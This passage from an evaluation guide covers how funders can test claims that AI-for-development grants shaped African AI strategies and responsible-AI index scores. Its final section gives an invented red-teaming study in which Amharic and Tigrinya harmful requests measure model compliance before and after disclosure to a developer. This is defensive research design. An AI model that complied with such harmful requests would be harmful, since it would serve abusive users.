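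A fund can reduce these problems by asking each applicant to submit their best one or two pieces of work, with the data and code, and having reviewers judge those. It should not mark work down just because AI helped write it. A Senegalese researcher who thinks in French or Wolof may use AI to publish good work in an English-language journal that would once have rejected it for its prose. That extra paper could be the kind of change an inclusion fund is meant to bring about.

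## Measuring whether policy changed

An evaluator can compare papers by hundreds of applicants, but Ghana has only one national AI strategy, and nobody can observe the strategy it would have written without a grant. Even if a fund works across Africa, its evaluator has only 54 countries to compare.

Partner countries change their AI policies for many reasons. National AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A fund that picked such countries and then did nothing would still have seen new strategies appear. UNESCO, the African Union, aid agencies, consultants and technology companies may all advise the same ministry, and an election can affect its policy more than any of these advisers.

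Policies also take a long time to draft, so a short grant could begin and end before officials finish. ICTworks described Nigeria's AI strategy as reportedly in development when Senegal, Benin and Rwanda had just published theirs. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates the Senegalese and Beninese strategies to 2023 and Nigeria's to 2025.

The people who know most about a policy often have reasons to give a biased account of it. A grantee that needs a renewal tends to overstate its own role. A minister may prefer to present the strategy as entirely national, or may praise a donor who could pay for the next one. Evaluators therefore need documents as well as interviews.

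### From attending to enforcing

Claims of influence range from attending a meeting to changing what a regulator does. A funder can grade each claim by where it falls in this range.

| Claim | What it establishes | Proof to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | The grantee was present | An attendance list |
| Consulted | An official heard the grantee's views | An invitation, minutes or dated comments |
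| Cited | An official document names the grantee's work | The page, and what the citation supports |
| Text adopted | The grantee's idea is in the final text | Drafts from before and after the grantee's advice |
| Rule enforced | Someone has to behave differently | Fines, cancelled contracts, court rulings or published registers |

Funders and grantees often blur these grades. FCDO reports that several AI4D grantees were consulted on national and continental policies, and two sentences later that they contributed to drafting six national strategies and the African Union's. Someone who spoke once at a public hearing could count as consulted, but contributing to drafting suggests that they wrote something. AI4D uses the stronger phrase "shaping discussions" to describe its researchers' attendance at two events in Geneva in 2026.

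Citations need checking too. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) counts 97 independent sources that cited the centre's work. The centre's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists citations by the UN's advisory body on AI and by UNESCO, but also one in an FCDO and Google report on a conference that the centre's observatory helped to organise. That last citation is poor evidence of influence because it comes from a co-host.

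The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* counts 170 cases in which an African country's frameworks cover one of the index's policy areas. The frameworks are legally enforceable in only 21% of these cases. The centre found evidence of implementation for about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Starting a training course is easier for a government than supervising an algorithm, so a grantee that works on fairness should expect to change written policies more often than practice.

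A high grade does not show that the grant caused the change, since the government might have passed and enforced the same rule anyway. The scale also misses defensive work. If a grantee persuades a ministry to drop a clause that would have legalised mass facial recognition, that success does not appear in the final text.

### Tracing a change to its causes

Evaluators use three main methods to test such claims without a comparison group. Contribution analysis suits a whole programme. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed it for cases where several causes act together, and the evaluators of the Think Tank Initiative used it. The steps are:

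1. State the policy change and the part that the programme supposedly played.
2. Write out the theory of change, with its assumptions and the other likely causes.
3. Collect the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write an account of the programme's contribution and mark its weak links.
5. Look for new evidence on those links, especially from people with no stake in the answer.
6. Revise the account, or abandon it.

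The result is a reasoned judgement that the programme probably contributed. But a plausible story is easy to write, and an evaluator may stop investigating once every link in the causal chain has some support.

Outcome harvesting works backwards from changes that have already happened. This helps with policy units, whose plans shift whenever a government does. Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed the method, which usually runs as follows:

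1. Agree with the funder on the period and the questions.
2. Search reports and ask grantees for changes in what other people did. Write down who changed what, when, where and how the grantee contributed.
3. Send each description back to the grantee to make it specific enough to check.
4. Ask informed outsiders whether it is accurate.
5. Sort the confirmed changes and look for patterns.
6. Discuss with the funder what to do differently.

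Outcome harvesting finds mostly successes because grantees supply the first list of outcomes. The evaluator can partly correct this by asking officials about advice they rejected, and by asking groups without a grant what they did to bring about the same changes.

Process tracing takes one causal claim and treats it much as a detective would:

1. Write the claim as a chain of events, with a named person or office acting at each link.
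2. Write at least one rival account.
3. Before looking, list the traces that each account would leave.
4. Decide how much each trace would reveal.
5. Search for all of them, including those that would sink the claim.
6. Adjust confidence in the claim.

Some evidence is necessary to support a claim that a grantee's advice shaped a policy. For example, the advice must have come before the government adopted the text. Evaluators call this a hoop test. Other evidence, called a smoking gun, is rare but nearly conclusive, such as an email in which a drafter thanks a researcher for a sentence and pastes it into the law. Failing to find such evidence proves little, since much advice is oral.

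The arithmetic is short:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a grantee changed a strategy. The grantee would appear on the ministry's list of drafters 90% of the time if it had changed the strategy and 40% of the time if it hadn't, since ministries also list people they ignored. Finding the grantee's name raises the probability to 69%, while not finding it would lower the probability to 14%. A dated draft containing the grantee's distinctive wording would turn up 30% of the time if the grantee had changed the strategy and 1% of the time if it hadn't. Finding both the name and the draft raises the probability to about 99%, while finding only the name leaves it at 61%. These percentages are invented, and two evaluators could choose different ones, but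 writing them down before the search at least prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that whatever they found was decisive.

### Who helped write Ghana's strategy?

FCDO lists Ghana's AI strategy among those that grantees helped draft in the year to March 2025, and credits the principal investigator of the AI4D laboratory at KNUST with contributing to it.

The claim is that AI4D paid for the investigator's time or research, the ministry then asked for advice, the investigator proposed something specific, and the drafters put it in the strategy, where it stayed. A rival account is that the ministry already had a nearly complete text based on international models and consulted local experts to show wide support.

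| Evidence | If it turns up | If a good search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dates showing that the advice came before adoption | The claim survives | The claim fails as worded |
| An invitation or committee list naming the investigator | It confirms access, but not influence | The claim becomes much weaker |
| A budget or timesheet showing that AI4D paid for the work | It links the influence to the grant | Another funder may deserve the credit |
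| Drafts from before and after the advice, with a distinctive new passage | Strong confirmation | Slightly weaker, since the advice may have been oral |
| An account by a drafter who has no AI4D money | Strong confirmation if it names a specific change | Little effect |
| The same passage in an earlier draft or an international text | It refutes the claim for that passage | The claim becomes stronger |

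OECD puts Ghana's adoption of its strategy in 2023, which conflicts with FCDO's version because nobody can have helped draft that text in 2024 or 2025. There are several innocent explanations. The investigator may have advised during AI4D's first phase, and FCDO may have counted the work in the wrong year. The ministry may have kept revising the text after the date in OECD's table. Or FCDO may have meant implementation, since it also lists Ghana among the countries where grantees helped put a strategy into practice. The minutes of one meeting could show which explanation is right.

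FCDO's account of the Ghanaian strategy gives the investigator's job title but does not quote the strategy, a draft of it or any official. A general commitment to fairness or gender equality in the strategy would not show AI4D's influence, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all UNESCO member states adopted, already contains both. A plan to test speech systems on Ghanaian accents would be stronger evidence, because the KNUST laboratory built a dataset of those accents. Even then, the evaluator would have to separate AI4D's contribution from that of FCDO's Ghana office.

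On this evidence, "consulted" is a fair grade for Ghana. A grade of "text adopted" would need a dated draft or a drafter's account. Kenya and Nigeria pass the timing test more easily, because the OECD dates both strategies to 2025. In Kenya, however, UNESCO appointed the Global Center on AI Governance, an AI4D grantee, to assess the country's readiness for ethical AI. If that assessment shaped the strategy, UNESCO and AI4D could both count it as their own result. In Nigeria, the centre trained policy analysts at the government's information technology agency in 2024. This is documented contact with the right office, but training analysts is very different from drafting a strategy. Work on Nigeria's strategy had apparently started before the British-funded phase of AI4D, so grantees could claim to have changed its content but not to have prompted it.

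### What AI4D's chosen index scores

AI4D measures its effect on policy by counting the African and Asian countries that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), not by tracing individual strategies. A country counts the same whether it has no AI4D grants or several, and whether its score rises by half a point or by 30.

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, describe how the index works. Local researchers collected public evidence from between November 2023 and September 2025 on 135 countries, and other reviewers checked it in several rounds. The index has 38 indicators:

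- Seventeen cover government policy on subjects such as children's rights, impact assessments and public procurement. Binding rules score higher than voluntary ones. Researchers also look for budgets, responsible bodies and programmes that put a policy into practice.
- Five cover civil society, including whether governments let it take part in AI policy.
- Fifteen cover background conditions, such as the rule of law, the price of devices and the share of low-carbon energy.
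- One covers government use of AI with unacceptable risks, such as social scoring.

The first 37 indicators fall into five dimensions. A country's raw score, from 0 to 100, is the average of its five dimension scores. The last indicator is a penalty for unacceptable use. Adams and colleagues multiply the raw score by 0.96 if they find one documented case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

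The penalty can count against a fund when its grantee succeeds. If a grantee proved that a government with a score of 50 was running an unlawful surveillance system, the score would fall to 48. Researchers documented unacceptable uses in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, which all have AI4D laboratories. A government that jails investigators might avoid the penalty because nobody can document what it does.

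Only one of the 17 policy indicators is specifically about safety and security, so the index would be a poor outcome measure for a fund that works on advanced AI.

### Why the two editions do not match

AI4D's measure requires comparing a country's 2026 score with its 2024 score, but Adeleke and colleagues do not use overall scores to compare the editions, because the method changed too much. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), background conditions only scaled the other results up or down, so a country with no activity on AI scored almost nothing. In 2026 those conditions became part of the score, so a country can now earn points for peace and cheap phones without having any AI policy.

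Among non-state groups, the index also counted the work of universities and companies in 2024, but only that of civil society organisations in 2026. South Africa shows how much such revisions can matter. *South Africa Tops Africa On Responsible AI Use Index* (Afadhali, 2024) reports that the country ranked 42nd in 2024, scoring 68.53 for the work of non-state groups but 3.26 for government frameworks. According to 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index*, it ranked 77th in 2026 with 29.68 points. Its overall score rose by two or three points while its rank fell by 35 places, a result that AI4D's measure would record as an improvement.

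Adeleke and colleagues matched 14 indicators across the editions, which allows narrower comparisons. An evaluator can check whether a country has a framework on each subject, what type it is and whether it is enforceable. For government programmes and civil society work, an evaluator can check only whether at least one exists. FCDO expected to report a positive result on its outcome measure in its 2026/27 review. It could still report a meaningful result if it replaced the overall score with the number of subjects on which a country has binding rules.

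### When a grantee keeps the score

The Global Center on AI Governance produces GIRAI, and IDRC and FCDO supported the second edition through AI4D. The two funders also support the centre's African observatory, which advises governments on AI policy. AI4D is therefore paying an organisation to measure results it helps to produce. FCDO also cites the release of the first edition as one of AI4D's achievements.

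Other grantees, including KNUST, LIRNEasia and Research ICT Africa, collaborated on the 2024 edition. They were sensible choices because they know their regions well, but a researcher who advised on a strategy may judge it more favourably than someone who had no part in it.

Any bias in the scores is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. Researchers who work closely with a government know where to find its documents, so countries with active AI4D grantees may get credit for programmes that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Nothing suggests that anyone has manipulated the scores. The centre's researchers archive their evidence, and several layers of reviewers check it. South Africa, where the centre is based, fell sharply in the ranking, which counts against crude favouritism.

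An outside audit could follow either of two examples. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits the Global Innovation Index, which the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, publishes. WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index* (2024) gives a range of plausible ranks for each economy, so readers can tell which differences depend on the choice of method. Adeleke and colleagues include a statistical pre-audit of missing data and modelling choices. Such checks test the calculations, but they cannot show whether someone read a national strategy too generously.

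People with no connection to AI4D would have to re-score a random sample of GIRAI's evidence, mainly to check whether the original scores were more generous in countries with AI4D grants than in others. GIRAI has 68,138 data points. Re-scoring 1% of them at 15 minutes each would take about 170 hours and cost about $6,800 at an assumed $40 an hour.

A second index would add scorers with different interests. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI. Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* reports that the 2025 ranking put Kenya 65th, South Africa 67th, Nigeria 72nd and Ghana 85th. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, scored 20 African countries on how far they had moved from strategy to implementation, and put Egypt and Ethiopia at the top. Ethiopia is not among the six African countries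 that scored above GIRAI's global average. The three rankings measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a funder that chooses its index after seeing the results can usually find a favourable one.

### Africa's average and Nigeria's rise

African countries averaged 21.79 points in 2026, compared with 35 for the world, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). Their 2024 average was 5.8, according to Dataphyte's *Nigeria trails Benin, Senegal in responsible AI*. Some of the rise came from the new scoring method, so a funder that claimed African AI governance had almost quadrupled during its programme would overstate the improvement.

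The gap between Africa's figure of 21.79 and the world's 35 is also poor evidence that AI4D failed. The two figures do not show how the gap has changed or what it would have been without the programme. The African figure covers 39 countries, many of which have no AI4D laboratory, and it includes conditions such as energy supply that a policy grant cannot alter.

Nigeria rose 42 places, from 80th to 38th, and its score went from 7.21 to 45.93. Something real probably changed, since TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* notes that the country also climbed 31 places in the Oxford Insights index. But the two results are not fully independent, because both indexes may reward the same new strategy.

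It is unclear how much AI4D contributed to Nigeria's rank. AI4D's Nigerian laboratory had not opened by April 2025, five months before GIRAI's evidence window closed. Nigeria's ministry credits its own strategy, its investment in skills and digital infrastructure, and international partnerships. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* adds that the index's makers praised a 2023 data protection law, which predates the British-funded phase. AI4D grantees may still have improved the strategy, but that cannot be seen from a rank. Nigeria also scored 63.45 for trust and safety and only 23.65 for the use of AI in public services, so an evaluator would learn more by asking which of the scored areas a grantee had worked on.

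### Countries with and without grants

The published overall scores are not comparable over time, so they cannot be used to fairly compare countries with and without AI4D grants. The example below uses invented averages of the number of subjects on which each country has an AI framework.

| Invented example | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries with grants | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
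| Ten countries without grants | 1.5 | 3.5 | +2.0 |

Subtracting one change from the other suggests that the grants added one subject per country. But the countries without grants improved more in percentage terms, by 133% against 100%. The same ambiguity appears in the real figures from the Global Center on AI Governance, which reports that Southern countries went from 2.5 subjects to 4.7 and Northern ones from 8.2 to 11.1. The South grew faster in percentage terms but added fewer subjects.

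A single country can also produce the whole effect. If one of the ten countries with grants adopted a broad strategy and went from two subjects to 14, the other nine would have gained 2.0 on average, the same as the countries without grants.

The dates in OECD's table allow a rough comparison between African countries with and without AI4D laboratories. AI4D has laboratories, open or planned, in 11 African countries. Eight of these had no national AI strategy at the end of 2023, and three of the eight (Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria) adopted one in the next two years, a rate of 38%. About 39 other African countries also had no strategy, and six of them adopted one in the same period, a rate of 15%. A gap at least this large in AI4D's favour would arise by chance about one time in six, and the laboratories in Ethiopia and Nigeria had not opened by April 2025. The table is also inconsistent, listing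 Zimbabwe under two dates and Lesotho as both finished and unfinished.

Better data would still leave several biases:

- AI4D may have chosen countries whose governments were already interested in AI, which would exaggerate its effect. Of the 11 laboratory countries, 27% had a strategy by the end of 2023, compared with roughly 10% of the others.
- AI4D's policy hubs serve whole regions, and it paid the African Union's development agency to write a model policy for every member state. If this helped the countries without laboratories, the comparison would understate AI4D's effect.
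- Scorers may know more about countries where they or their colleagues have grants.
- Grantees who know the index can suggest adding a paragraph on each of its subjects to a draft strategy. The score would rise even if nobody acted on those paragraphs.

The sample is also small. If all 11 laboratory countries are among the 39 African countries in the index, an evaluator could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. It is too early to measure an effect in Asia, because the observatory led by LIRNEasia started after GIRAI's evidence window closed.

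### International forums

Influence on an international text is easier to trace than influence on a ministry if negotiators circulate successive drafts. Before a session, the grantee should send the funder its proposed wording, the date, and the names of the delegations it plans to approach. Afterwards, an evaluator can find the draft in which each proposal first appeared and ask the delegation that introduced it where the wording came from.

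The evaluator also has to search earlier texts, because diplomats reuse wording from other meetings and a sentence in the Geneva text could have come from several sources. Suppose a grantee made 12 proposals and three are in the final text. If two of the three were already in a previous UN resolution, the grantee has one possible success out of 12. A report that mentioned only the three matches would make the grantee look much more successful.

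The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI's submission to the UN dialogue would be a good test of whether influence can be traced through wording. Many groups share its call for independent evaluators, so finding that call in a later text would be weak evidence of the network's influence. A specific method or list of languages would be easier to recognise.

### Company practice

GIRAI does not score what companies do, so a fund that hopes to influence them needs another baseline. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) gives investors comparable information on how companies govern AI, by sector and region. Partnership on AI (2026) has announced a public record of responsible AI practice. The fund also needs to account for general trends. Average transparency scores for AI companies fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If a grantee persuaded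 one company to keep publishing its safety tests during that decline, comparing the company before and after would show no change, even though the grantee had achieved something.

Grantees who test models can measure their influence more directly. In an invented example, a team writes 400 harmful requests in Amharic, finds that a model complies with 40% of them, and sends half the requests to the developer. It keeps the other half secret and runs a similar test in Tigrinya without reporting the results to anyone. Six months later, it tests the new version of the model.

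| Requests | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic, sent to the developer | 40% | 10% |
| Amharic, kept secret | 40% | 18% |
| Tigrinya, not reported | 38% | 30% |

The eight-point fall in Tigrinya suggests that the model was improving anyway. The fall for the secret Amharic requests was 22 points, so the report may account for about 14 of them. The fall was larger for the requests that the developer received, which suggests that it fixed some of those examples without solving the wider problem. The 14-point estimate would be too low if better Amharic safeguards also helped in Tigrinya, a related language, and too high if another group had reported Amharic failures in the same months. A dated reply from the developer, naming the report and the change it made, would be strong evidence that the report led to the change. The funder could ask for that reply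 in the agreement under which the developer receives the requests.
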